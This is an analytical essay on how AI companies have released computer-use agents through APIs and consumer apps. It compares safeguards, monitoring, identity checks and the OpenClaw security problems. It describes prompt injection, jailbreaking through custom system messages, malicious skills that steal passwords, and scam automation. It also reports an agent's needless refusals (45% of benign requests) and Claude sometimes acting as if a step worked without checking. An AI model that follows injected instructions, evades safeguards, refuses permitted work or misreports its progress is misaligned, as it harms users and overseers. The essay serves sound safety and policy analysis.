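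Watch mode, which paused Operator on sensitive sites when the user stopped paying attention, also depended on OpenAI's interface. Through an API, OpenAI receives requests and screenshots from the developer's program, and these don't show whether anyone is watching.

OpenAI also prevented the hosted browser from opening websites that could enable activities its policies prohibit. A block like this works even if an attacker has fooled the model. In the API, OpenAI's check for sensitive websites can only produce a warning for the developer's program to handle, because the page is open on someone else's machine.

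OpenAI trained Operator to refuse tasks such as stock trades, banking transactions and high-stakes decisions like whether to accept a job application. In OpenAI's tests, Operator refused 94% of these high-risk tasks and 97% of harmful ones, such as buying illegal goods. This caution made the product less useful. On a standard test of needless refusals, Operator refused 45% of requests it should have accepted, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

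Refusals come from training, so they can weaken from one version to the next, while a website block applies whichever model is using the browser. The original Operator refused 92% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, and the May 2025 version refused 98%. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, refused 89%, according to OpenAI.

Owning the interface also helps with false alarms. Willison describes a user typing "I can assist with any user request" as the caption for a meme. Operator treated the words as a possible attack and paused, but the user could press a button to mark the screen as safe and continue. The channels still differ in this way in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, says that when a monitor flags a possibly unauthorized action, users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's Codex coding tool may get to review it.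 In the API, the task simply stops. This is probably safer, because OpenAI can't be sure that a developer's program will show the warning to a person.

### The risks OpenAI saw in the API

OpenAI added four risks to Operator's system card when it released the API version. Each one is a reason to doubt that releasing through an API is the more cautious choice.

The model made more mistakes outside the browser. According to OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025), it completed 58.1% of the tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, where people completed 78.2%. That is about 74% of the human score, while on OSWorld's desktop tasks it reached about 53% of the human score. Mistakes were Anthropic's reason for starting with an API. At OpenAI, they were more likely in the API than in the consumer product, because developers could use the model in desktop programs, which it handled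 worst.

Developers could also change the system message, the standing instructions for how a model should behave in a product. This made it easier to jailbreak the model, or get it to do things OpenAI had trained it to refuse. ChatGPT agent launched without custom developer messages, so developers couldn't jailbreak it this way. But this also prevents honest developers from using a system message to add safeguards, such as telling an expense agent never to press Submit.

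A successful prompt injection could also do more harm on a local operating system than in Operator's hosted browser. The extent of the harm depended on whether the developer used a container or a personal laptop, so the API allowed both safer and more dangerous setups than OpenAI's own product.

OpenAI's last concern was misuse at a larger scale, such as automated spam or fraud. Suppose a scammer wants to send 10,000 messages from a webmail account. Operator is supposed to ask for confirmation before it sends each one, and watch mode pauses the task if he leaves the page. At 10 seconds per confirmation, he would spend about 28 hours clicking. With the API, his program can confirm each message and run many agents at once. He might also write a script that clicks the buttons on Operator's page, so OpenAI's interface slows this kind of abuse but doesn't rule it out.

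Before the API release, OpenAI had testers try to jailbreak the model, get it to make harmful mistakes outside the browser, and find sensitive tasks where it failed to ask for confirmation. The company concluded that the existing safeguards helped but that mistakes and misuse by developers were still possible, so it expanded its monitoring for jailbreaks and suspicious patterns of use.

OpenAI also limited the API release to selected developers in usage tiers 3 to 5. This kept out new accounts, but developers in higher tiers can usually send more requests, so a dishonest one could do more damage. In the OpenAI forum thread *What are criterias to access the `computer-use-preview` besides tier 3 api?*, a user claimed that the company also used undisclosed criteria, such as an organization's age and past usage. If so, outsiders couldn't judge whether the selection had much to do with safety.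 Even so, OpenAI's API release was narrower than Anthropic's public beta.

### Who gets access and whose machine is exposed

OpenAI compared an API with a hosted browser, while Amodei compared an API with control of consumers' own computers, so both companies could be right. Choosing between an API and a consumer product involves deciding both who can use the model and which machine it can access.

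| | Isolated machine | User's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic's sample container, October 2024 | The same API connected to a developer's laptop |
| Consumers | Operator's hosted browser, January 2025 | Claude's desktop app, March 2026 |

Desktop mistakes and injections on a local operating system are dangerous because they can harm the machine the model controls, so they would be much less serious if every developer used a container. Containers would not prevent altered system messages or automated fraud, which come from letting people write programs that direct the model. A scammer could run a thousand agents in isolated containers and still defraud people.

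An isolated machine doesn't protect the accounts a user opens on it either. Willison advised people to start a new Operator session for every task, so the agent couldn't use logins from earlier ones. For purchases, he suggested entering payment details at the checkout and wiping the session right after. Few subscribers would do this every time they ordered groceries. OpenAI could have made a new session for each task the default, but people would have had to sign in again each time.

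A company could also make the two decisions separately, for example by offering developers an API that only controls machines the company hosts. Developers could then build products without putting their laptops at risk. But much of the demand for computer use comes from businesses with old software on their own systems. OpenAI says the automation firm Luminai used the new tool to process applications and enroll people for a large community service organization within days, after older automation methods had struggled for months. A machine on OpenAI's servers often couldn't reach software like this unless the business opened its network to it.

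### How the two orders compare

The table compares Anthropic's API release in October 2024 with OpenAI's release of Operator three months later.

| | Anthropic: API first | OpenAI: hosted browser first |
|---|---|---|
| User skill | The developer can write or run a program, but the developer's customers may have no technical skill | Subscribers need no technical skill |
| Isolation | Anything from an empty container to a personal laptop | The same kind of remote browser for everyone, with access to the sites the user signs in to |
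| Visibility to the company | Requests and screenshots, but not the developer's customers | The browser session, the user's confirmations and whether the user is still there |
| Scale of misuse | One program can direct many agents | Users can run several tasks at once, but confirmations and watch mode slow them down |
| Ease of withdrawal | The company can cut off access, but this breaks products that customers rely on | The company can change or close one product for everyone |

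Developers using an API are clearly more skilled than consumers, but this only helps if they use that skill to protect people. A hosted browser is isolated more predictably and lets the AI company see much more of what goes wrong. For example, if Operator sent an expense claim with the wrong total, OpenAI could in principle check whether the employee had seen a confirmation and how quickly she approved it. With an API, OpenAI might see the screenshot of the form but not know whether the developer had shown it to her.

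This visibility reduces users' privacy. OpenAI could train its models on data from Operator unless the subscriber turned off a setting, whereas by default it doesn't train on the data of businesses that use its API. A company that watches its users closely can fix problems sooner, but it also collects a record of their shopping, email and travel. Subscribers could limit the loss of privacy if they remembered to delete their browsing data and sign out of every site, which took one click.

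OpenAI could withdraw Operator more easily than a company could withdraw an agent that runs inside other firms' products. It replaced Operator's model in May 2025, then in July made Operator part of ChatGPT and announced that the separate website would close within weeks. It could make these changes in one place. Developers often want a model to stay the same because they have tested their software with it, so an AI company may hesitate to remove even a flawed version.

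### Scams and other deliberate misuse

Operator's system card separates harms that start with the user, the model, or the website. Confirmations can catch the model's mistakes and some attacks from websites. They offer little protection against a dishonest user, who will approve the harmful action because he asked for it. To stop such a user, the company has to refuse the task, block the website, or notice the pattern and close the account.

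Amodei expected petty scams to come first. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he also mentioned, among the problems Anthropic had thought about, CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

OpenAI's tests of Operator make his expectation about scams plausible. The agent was fairly good at filling in ordinary web forms, which takes much the same skill as opening fake accounts. In one test, it registered with a cloud provider and started a rented machine in 60% of attempts. It was bad at the kind of work that might lead to a catastrophe. It succeeded in only 1% of attempts at a set of tasks with biological design tools and suppliers, partly because it misread long strings of DNA letters.

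These tests measured ability, so they don't show how often criminals used Operator or whether they preferred the API. A good comparison would count the accounts each company closed for fraud in each channel, relative to users and tasks. It would also have to adjust for differences in detection, because a company that sees more of its users' activity will catch more fraud.

Developer accounts also make it harder to stop a scammer without affecting honest customers. If an Operator subscriber ran a scam, OpenAI could warn him or revoke his access without affecting anyone else. A developer's account may serve thousands of honest customers and one scammer. If the AI company closes the account, it cuts off the honest customers too. If it waits for the developer to find the scammer, the fraud may continue for days. The developer could send a separate anonymous label for each customer so that the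 AI company could block one person, but the company would still depend on the developer to label people honestly.

### Access by verified identity

A company can also decide who gets access by checking each person's identity and intended use. This addresses deliberate misuse more directly than choosing between an API and a consumer product, since anyone with a credit card can sign up for either.

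OpenAI took this approach with the cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, the company concluded that Astra could find and develop exploits for unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access program, though OpenAI declined to name the organizations.

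OpenAI planned to extend access beyond the testers through Daybreak Blue, a program for approved people who defend computer systems. A related program, Daybreak Red, covers more specialized work such as penetration testing, in which a hired team breaks into a customer's systems to find weaknesses. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes OpenAI as saying it controls access through identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations.

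OpenAI's help page for an earlier stage of the program, based on its GPT-5.5 model, shows how such a check works. An applicant describes its organization, its security skills and the work it wants to do. OpenAI then reviews the application, and paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval. An approved organization may test only systems it owns or has explicit permission to test. It must also keep this work in a separate account that doesn't serve customers, so that one scammer can't hide among thousands of honest users.

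OpenAI later loosened that separation for selected security firms. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) reports that 16 companies, including IBM and Cloudflare, can use the restricted models in their work for clients, who receive the results but not the models. This spreads the benefits to organizations that couldn't run the models safely themselves. However, no fixed set of safeguards applies to every job, so a client's protection depends partly on its contract with the security firm. The firm has much the same role as the developer of an expense agent, although OpenAI has checked the firm's identity.

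Identity checks have other drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had run into high refusal rates with AI models, and that OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended. A small hospital or an independent researcher may have a good reason to use the restricted functions but lack the record that helps a large firm get approved. OpenAI also profits from its choice of customers, and according to Fortune, it sees cyber defense sales as a critical source of revenue. If it published its approval criteria and the share of applicants it rejected, outsiders could better judge whether it was selecting for safety.

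A company also cannot rely on identity checks alone, because people without approval will try to get around the model's refusals. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. Verified users can also make mistakes or have their accounts stolen, and an honest employee's agent can open a malicious email.

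Investigating everyone who wants help with an expense claim would be excessive, but a company could apply the same idea to the functions that scammers need most. Anyone could use an agent to fill in a form or send a few emails, but only verified organizations could have it open hundreds of accounts or contact thousands of strangers. If the company enforced these limits in both its API and its consumer product, a scammer would gain less by switching between them.

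## How control reached personal computers

Once an AI company sells access to a model through an API, anyone can write a program that connects the model to a personal computer. If the author publishes the program for free, people who couldn't have written it can install it and use it with their own API keys. They can then have the model control their computers even if the company has held back its own consumer product, and the program's author decides which safeguards to include.

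In early 2026, many people gave an AI agent called OpenClaw control of their personal computers. Over the rest of the year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave their models control of users' computers.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is open-source software, so anyone can read, copy and change its code. VentureBeat describes it as a framework that lets AI models control computers autonomously. Users typically give it an API key for a model and access to the computer's command line, as well as to email and other accounts. They can then add skills, which are packages of instructions and code for particular tasks. Skills come from ClawHub, the public registry that also carries the Gemini browser script described earlier.

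OpenClaw can do much of its work without using the screen. An agent that can run commands and open every file doesn't have to click through a mail program to find someone's bank statements. Even if Anthropic had left computer use out of its API, people could have built something like OpenClaw on any model that was good at writing commands.

OpenClaw spread very quickly. *OpenClaw Security Crisis Deepens* (2026), published by the anonymous site Clawspiral, reports 368,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and 12 million downloads in about three months. Neither figure is a count of users, since a star is little more than a bookmark and one person can download a program many times. According to the security company Adversa AI, the internet-scanning firm Censys saw the number of publicly reachable OpenClaw installations rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in less than a week.

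Those installations were reachable because of a common setup mistake. Tenable, another security firm, reports that many users left the web page for managing OpenClaw open to the whole internet. Admin By Request cites a count of more than 135,000 exposed installations in 82 countries, including over 50,000 on which attackers could have run their own commands. CyberDesserts' *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) reports a lower count of 63,070 live installations. An exposed page doesn't mean that anyone broke in, and several of these sources sell security products. Even by the lower count, tens of thousands of people had made their agents easy to find.

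OpenClaw's own code had flaws too. In the best-known one, the management page accepted a server address from a link without checking it. If a user clicked a malicious link, the page sent the attacker a token, which works like a password, and the attacker could then run commands on the user's computer. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Dragos, in *OpenClaw Security Guide*, counts 300 published security advisories since February 2026.

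Skills were a third source of trouble. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish one on ClawHub, according to Adversa AI. By March 1, researchers had confirmed 1,184 malicious skills among roughly 10,700, or about 11%. Some installed a program on Macs that collected saved passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Skills run with all of the agent's permissions, so if the employee added a malicious one that promised to file expense claims, it could send her passwords to a stranger.

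None of these failures required the model to make a mistake. A more reliable model wouldn't have put a password on the management page or removed the malicious skills. Amodei argued for starting with an API because developers would add guardrails. But OpenClaw divided the developer's work among the people who wrote the program, the strangers who wrote its skills, and the user who chose its settings, and nobody was responsible for all of it.

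AI companies had few ways to stop this. A company can cancel the key of a user who breaks its rules, but the user can switch to another company's model, and the company can't repair or withdraw a program that someone else published. In March 2026, Nvidia released NemoClaw, a framework meant to make OpenClaw easier to set up and to add security controls. Microsoft, as quoted by Penligent, warned of "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials", meaning that OpenClaw runs strangers' code on a computer where the user's logins remain active. Anthropic soon had a competing product.

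### Anthropic: folders first, then the screen

Anthropic gave Claude access to consumers' own computers in two steps. It released Claude Cowork on January 12, 2026, as a research preview for subscribers to its Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), developers had begun using Claude Code for almost everything besides programming, so the company built a simpler version for other people.

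In Cowork, the user chooses a folder in which Claude can read, edit and create files. For example, Claude can turn screenshots into a list of expenses without seeing the rest of the disk. Anthropic warned at launch that Claude could delete files if it misread an instruction. According to Anthropic's safety guide, Cowork now requires the user's explicit permission before it permanently deletes anything.

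The article *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Code-like for general computing* raised the concern that less technical users might not understand the risks they were taking, while people who used Claude Code probably did.

Anthropic extended Cowork to subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan on January 16, four days after launch, then to business customers on January 23 and Windows users on February 10. By comparison, it tested its Chrome extension for about three months before opening it to all Max subscribers. Four days is long enough to catch a fault that affects many people at once, but not one that appears only after weeks of ordinary use.

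The second step came on March 23, when Claude gained control of the screen, mouse and keyboard for Pro and Max subscribers with a Mac. Anthropic made screen control the last resort:

1. Claude first looks for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack.
2. If there is no connector, it works in a browser.
3. If the browser won't do either, it operates the desktop.

Anthropic gives speed and reliability as the reasons. Claude can read Slack messages through a connector in seconds, but clicking through the Slack app takes much longer and leads to more errors. The order also helps with privacy, because a screenshot shows Claude whatever is visible on the screen. For the expense claim, Claude could fetch the three emails through the Gmail connector and fill in the form in a browser. It would need the desktop only if the employer used an expense program with no website.

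When Claude operates the desktop, the app enforces permissions for each application and blocks investment and cryptocurrency apps by default. Other limits depend on Claude's training, which discourages it from trading stocks, entering sensitive data or collecting images of faces. Anthropic warns that these trained guardrails "aren't absolute" and tells users not to rely on them in place of blocking an app. Anthropic also scans the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for signs of prompt injection.

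Anthropic's advice on supervision fits poorly with the way it promoted computer use. The company tells users to monitor Claude's work, especially at first. But in its launch post, it recommends pairing computer use with Dispatch, which lets people assign tasks from a phone. It gives the example of Claude preparing a morning briefing while the user is on a train, where they can't see a wrong click on the computer at home.

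John Voorhees of the website MacStories tested Dispatch on launch day. VentureBeat reported that Claude succeeded at six tasks, such as finding a screenshot, and failed at six others, such as opening an app. Voorhees concluded that it wasn't good enough to rely on away from his desk. The failed tasks were left undone, so the test provides little evidence of how often Claude causes harm.

Anthropic has since extended the feature to Windows and now calls it a beta instead of a research preview. Claude for Operators, an unofficial guide, dates the Windows version to April 3. On recent versions of macOS, Claude works in background windows by default, which lets the user keep working but also makes it easier to forget about the agent.

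Individuals can use screen control in the desktop app, but business customers on Team and Enterprise plans still can't, although many have security staff and are better equipped to supervise it. One possible reason is that Anthropic's audit logs didn't record Cowork activity at the March launch, as VentureBeat reported, so an employer would have had no central record of what Claude did.

### OpenAI and Google

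OpenAI followed on April 16 with Codex, which more than three million developers used each week. *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced that Codex could operate any app on a Mac with its own cursor, and that several agents could work at once. OpenAI also began with developers, but it let the model control their personal computers instead of a container. Anyone who signed in to the Codex app with a ChatGPT account could use the feature, except in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

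Codex asks for permission before it uses each app, though the user can choose "Always allow". OpenAI also prevents it from operating terminal apps, because it could type commands there and get around the approval rules it normally follows when running them.

OpenAI soon let Codex work without a person at the computer. In May, about five weeks after the launch, MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reported the new option, which users have to turn on. It suits people who start tasks from another device. By early June, Codex could also operate Windows computers, according to *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026). On Windows, it takes over the whole desktop while it works, so the user has to wait or follow its progress from a phone.

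Google took longer to extend computer use beyond websites. In May 2026, its developer guide still described computer use as a preview feature for website tasks, one that might be "prone to errors and security vulnerabilities". In June, Google added computer use to Gemini 3.5 Flash for developers, and the current guide covers browsers, phones and desktops.

Consumers got file access next. MacRumors' *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation* (2026) describes a July update that let Google's Spark agent work in folders the user linked. For instance, it could copy figures from saved invoices into a budget spreadsheet. Like Anthropic, Google gave its agent access to folders before control of the screen.

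Google added screen control to its Gemini app for Mac on November 19. Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* explains that Gemini works in a background window and shows a live preview in the chat. The user chooses which apps it can access and approves key actions. Appleosophy's *Google’s Gemini App for Mac Can Now Control Desktop Apps*, citing Bloomberg, adds that Gemini pauses for logins and payments.

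As another safeguard, Gemini makes a temporary copy of every file it touches, according to TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac*. Google deletes the copies after 24 hours, or sooner if the user is happy with the result and starts a new task. If the agent overwrites the hotel bill, the employee can restore it that afternoon, but probably not when her manager asks for it a week later. The copies also can't undo an email or a payment. AppleInsider's *Gemini can now control Mac apps, but you still shouldn't let it* (2026) called handing over control "a bad idea" because of the security risks.

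Some agents still use remote machines instead of the user's own. In September OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that run all the time and use a computer in the cloud. MacRumors' *OpenAI Codex Update Adds Computer Use, Image Generation, and Memory on Mac* (2026) includes an item comparing them to Muse, a Meta agent that also has a cloud computer. Consumers can now choose between an agent on their own machine and one on a company's, and sometimes the same company offers both.

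### What the operating system controls

An agent on a Mac needs the user to grant it permission in both macOS and the AI company's app. Three macOS permissions matter most.

| Permission | What it lets an app do | Use by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen Recording | See the windows of other apps | Codex reads the expense form |
| Accessibility | Click and type in other apps | Codex presses Submit |
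| Full Disk Access | Read files, email, messages and browsing history directly | Muse reads the user's messages |

When an app first tries to control the Mac through its accessibility features, macOS alerts the user, who must then allow access in the system settings, as Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* explains. But Heise's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* points out that once Codex has the first two permissions, it can in principle do anything on the computer. The setting that controls which apps Codex may use is in Codex itself.

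Apple therefore controls whether Codex can operate the Mac at all, and OpenAI's software controls the rest. If a bug made Codex ignore its own list, macOS probably wouldn't stop it from opening the employee's mail. The same is true of any agent that enforces its own limits, including one from a developer with no security staff.

Apple would find it hard to tighten the Accessibility permission without hurting people who can't see the screen or hold a mouse, because they rely on software such as screen readers that needs to read and operate other apps. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* credits Apple's accessibility team with the technology that made Codex's computer use feature possible.

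The permission system also relies on a person clicking "Allow". An agent that controls the mouse could approve its own requests, so the protection again comes from the AI company. OpenAI prevents Codex from accepting security prompts or logging in as an administrator.

On October 2, 2026, Apple responded to AI agents by announcing stricter controls on Full Disk Access, a macOS permission it created mainly for backup programs. Apple warned that some developers were using the permission in ways that could expose people's files and messages without their full understanding. Users will have to take more explicit action to grant it, but Apple didn't say when the controls will arrive or how they will work, according to Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026).

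Apple's announcement followed a dispute about Meta's Muse. A journalist had alleged that Muse accessed private messages on a Mac, and Meta had replied that Muse could read messages only if the user granted Full Disk Access and turned on a separate connector. The AZB's *Apple to Tighten Mac Full Disk Access Rules* notes that Apple didn't name Muse or any other app, so the connection between the dispute and the announcement is a guess.

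Apple's change would help against an agent or a malicious OpenClaw skill that reads the disk directly. It would help less against an agent that opens the mail program and reads the screen, since that requires the other two permissions.

Windows has a setting called "Experimental agentic features", which is off by default. Komando (2026), in *AI apps want the keys to your computer*, explains that turning it on lets AI agents work in the Documents, Desktop, Downloads and Pictures folders. Many people keep their receipts and tax forms in those folders. Anthropic's setup instructions for Claude on Windows don't mention this setting, so it may not restrict agents from companies other than Microsoft.

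Komando advises Mac users to turn off all three macOS permissions for AI apps. This would protect them but also disable local control. Operating systems don't yet offer much between granting these permissions and turning them off, such as a permission that lets an agent use only an expense program.

### The developer stage and the consumer stage overlapped

Anthropic released local control to consumers while its API tool for developers was still in beta. The API tool entered beta in October 2024 and became generally available in August 2026, five months after the Mac preview began.

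| Date in 2026 | Release | Who could use it | What the agent could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 12 | Claude Cowork | Max subscribers with a Mac | Folders the user chose |
| March 23 | Claude's control of the desktop | Pro and Max subscribers with a Mac | Apps the user approved |
| April 16 | Codex's control of the desktop | Codex app users with a Mac, outside much of Europe | Apps the user approved |
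| June | Computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash | Developers | Any machine the developer connected |
| July 1 | Gemini Spark on the Mac | Subscribers to some plans | Folders the user linked |
| August | General availability of Anthropic's API tool | Developers | Any machine the developer connected |
| November 19 | Gemini's control of the desktop | Paying adult subscribers in the US | Apps the user approved |

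Even so, developers had used Anthropic's tool for 17 months before any consumer could let Claude operate a Mac through Anthropic's own app. But if Anthropic had treated the developer stage as a test to complete first, consumers would have waited until at least August.

The API tool also became the more mature product. When it became generally available, Anthropic added a browser tool that reads the structure of a web page, so an agent can select a button without guessing its position from a picture. Healthcare companies that sign an agreement with Anthropic can now use the API tool for work covered by HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. The consumer version is still in beta and comes with a warning not to let Claude process medical information on users' desktops.

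This difference is reasonable because a healthcare company can run the model on an isolated machine and keep records of its work. It also means that "developers first" at Anthropic can refer to either access or a finished product. Developers got both first, but consumers got access while the developer product was still changing.

### Better safeguards or more competition?

By March 2026, Anthropic's newer models clicked more accurately than the 2024 model and resisted prompt injection better. Its desktop app also had permission screens and app blocking, which the original API tool had left to developers. Anthropic could reasonably argue that this was a different product from the one Amodei had refused to release in 2024.

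No safeguard had become good enough to explain the timing of the March launch. Persistent attackers could still get past the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Anthropic warned in the launch post that Claude makes mistakes and that threats keep changing.

Competition explains the date better. VentureBeat argued that Anthropic's timing was "not accidental", because OpenClaw had shown that people wanted agents on their own computers and would tolerate flaws. Nvidia had released NemoClaw a week earlier. Nolan (2026) had already reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* that Cowork could endanger dozens of startups.

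OpenAI's launch came 24 days after Anthropic's. OpenAI could hardly have built the feature in that time, so the two companies had probably been working on it in parallel. This suggests a third explanation, that both companies' models became capable enough for desktop work at about the same time. The launches would then have come close together even if neither company was reacting to the other.

The speed of each expansion also seems to have been a commercial decision. Anthropic went from Macs to Windows in 11 days, which left little time to learn from Mac users, so it probably started with Macs mainly for engineering reasons. The restrictions seem to have come more from caution. Anthropic gave up some sales by not offering the feature to business customers, and Google put work into backup copies that few people would have demanded. Competition and better models probably determined when the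 companies released local control, while safety concerns affected what the products could do.

OpenClaw makes it harder to judge whether Anthropic released its app too early. Switching to an app that asks about each program was almost certainly safer for people who already ran OpenClaw with access to their whole disk, but the new app added a risk for people who had no agent. VentureBeat quoted one person who was excited about the launch for "non-tech folks" who didn't want to set up OpenClaw or didn't know how. Those people belong to the second group, and they are the consumers Amodei was worried about in 2024. If most of Claude's new users resemble them, the existence of OpenClaw does little to justify an early release.

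### No published condition

In their launch posts for desktop control, the three companies didn't name any release condition that the product had met, such as a maximum rate of serious errors, a required level of resistance to prompt injection, or a minimum period of testing with developers. The companies may have used such thresholds internally, but outsiders can't check whether the products met them.

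Anthropic's stated reason for the March release was that it was "sharing it early" to learn where computer use worked and where it fell short, and it had given a similar reason for Cowork in January. On this view, the company releases the product to gather evidence, so it can't require all of that evidence beforehand. This reasoning is sensible for questions that only ordinary users can answer, such as which tasks they choose, but less convincing for prompt injection, which Anthropic can test with hired attackers before anyone installs the app.

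The companies published limits on who could use the feature, by plan, platform, country or age. These limits reduced the number of people at risk, but the companies didn't say in their launch posts whether the reason was safety, legal caution or a shortage of computing capacity. When OpenAI later let Codex work on a locked Mac, it didn't announce a test that Codex had to pass first. Anthropic's help page doesn't give the criteria for moving Claude's desktop control from research preview to beta.

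A published condition would be useful only if it relied on a hard enough test. In November 2025, Anthropic could have promised to release local control once fewer than 2% of attacks on its browser extension succeeded. It would have met that condition the same month, but its later test with stronger attackers showed that the model was much easier to fool than the first result suggested.

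## What a developer stage teaches, and what waiting costs

Anthropic said in both 2024 and 2026 that it was releasing computer use partly to learn from the people who used it. Releasing to developers first can teach an AI company a lot, but developers' tasks and habits differ from those of consumers, and people who can't program have to wait.

### What an AI company can see through its API

Anthropic receives the requests and screenshots from a developer's program, but it doesn't see most of the consequences on the developer's machine.

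| What happens | What Anthropic can learn through the API |
|---|---|
| The model refuses to send a message | It can see the request and the refusal |
| A receipt contains a hidden instruction | It can scan the screenshot while processing it |
| One account runs the same suspicious task 500 times | It can find the pattern if it keeps enough traffic to compare requests |
| The model attaches the wrong receipt | It can see the screen but may not know which receipt was right |
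| A wrong total gets the employee into trouble a week later | Nothing, unless someone reports it |
| A customer gives up on the agent after a bad mistake | At most, that the account sends fewer requests |

Anthropic may also know little about who its developers are. The AI Agent Index entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, part of a public database of AI agents, lists no identity checks or other customer restrictions for the first release. Anthropic could trace 500 requests to one account without knowing whether the account belonged to a software tester or a scammer.

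An AI company can compare requests only if it keeps them. By default, OpenAI stores abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days, but approved customers can exclude their content. Anthropic offers zero data retention agreements that also cover computer use. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, under the standard agreement the company doesn't store prompts or replies after responding. It keeps the results of its safety classifiers, but if a classifier misses an attack, nobody at Anthropic can review the screenshot later.

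Customers have good reasons to want these agreements. A hospital that uses an agent to fill in patient records, for example, doesn't want copies of its screens on another company's servers. But the same privacy makes it harder for Anthropic to learn from how the hospital uses the agent.

In June 2026, Anthropic adopted a different data retention rule for its strongest models. It keeps prompts and replies for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse is detectable only across many requests. Some business customers can get a temporary exemption while Anthropic introduces a system that keeps the monitoring data in storage the customer controls.

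OpenAI is trying to detect such patterns without keeping the data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In August, it was still testing the system with early customers. If the system works, AI companies could learn more about misuse without giving up their customers' privacy.

### How a finding becomes a safeguard

Anthropic built a monitoring system for the computer-use launch that shows how developer traffic can lead to new protections. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, explain that a single request is often ambiguous. Someone who asks Claude to click a button might be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The system therefore looks at each account's activity as a whole:

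1. A model condenses each exchange, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred.
2. It combines many of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report with references to typical exchanges.
3. It assigns the report a level of harm.
4. Anthropic's staff review the worrying reports, check the exchanges they refer to along with a random sample, and warn or ban users who have broken the rules.

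Anthropic gave the model a list of possible harms but told it to flag anything else clearly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't on the list. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst misuse Sumers and colleagues report was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces. This is close to Amodei's prediction that petty scams would come first. Anthropic also uses the findings to decide where it needs new classifiers.

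Staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to assess harm. That figure doesn't measure how much misuse the system catches, which is much harder to know. The system also looks for harmful patterns of use, so it may miss a one-off mistake, such as an honest developer's agent sending a hotel bill to the wrong person.

Retraining the model takes an extra step, because Anthropic promises not to train on retained API data without the customer's permission. If Claude keeps failing on one customer's expense form, Anthropic can ask for permission or build a similar form and train on that. Attacks are easier to reproduce than a customer's form, which is why OpenAI could update Operator's prompt injection monitor within a day of a testing session.

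Developers help with ordinary faults too. Asteroid (2026), a company that automates healthcare software, says it spent months testing Anthropic's latest computer-use tool in real healthcare systems before the tool's general release. The tool can now drag and zoom, which Claude couldn't do in 2024. Anthropic's guide also explains common causes of missed clicks, such as a high-resolution Mac display with twice as many pixels in each direction as the program accounts for. Developers probably reported some of these problems, though Anthropic doesn't say which.

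Some faults have outlasted the developer stage. Anthropic still warns, as it did in 2024, that Claude sometimes acts as if a step has worked without checking that it has. Almost two years of feedback made this problem well known, but developers still have to guard against it.

### Why a clean record among developers proves little

Suppose developers run 10,000 tasks without a serious incident. If each task has the same probability *p* of causing one, and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

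*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

The record is therefore still consistent with a rate of about 3 serious incidents in 10,000 tasks. At 10 million consumer tasks a day, that would be about 3,000 incidents daily. Dividing three by the number of clean tasks gives the approximate upper limit on the rate, so a company would need about 3 million clean tasks to rule out a rate above one in a million.

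Even this limit assumes that the AI company hears about every incident and that all the tasks are of one kind. The table shows how much weaker the same record is as evidence without those assumptions.

| The clean record | Highest rate it leaves possible |
|---|---|
| 10,000 independent tasks, with every incident reported | 3 in 10,000 tasks |
| 10,000 independent tasks, with only one incident in ten reported | 30 in 10,000 tasks |
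| 20 scripts that each ran 500 times and behaved the same way every time | 14 in 100 scripts |
| 100 mailbox tasks among the 10,000 | 3 in 100 mailbox tasks |

The third row matters because developers often automate one task and repeat it. If a script works the first time, the next 499 runs may add almost no evidence, so 10,000 runs spread across 20 scripts are closer to 20 pieces of evidence.

The last row matters most for a consumer release. If an agent made a serious error in one of every 500 tasks in a personal mailbox, developers who ran only 100 such tasks would have an 82% chance of seeing none (0.998¹⁰⁰). Consumers who then ran 10,000 would see about 20 on average.

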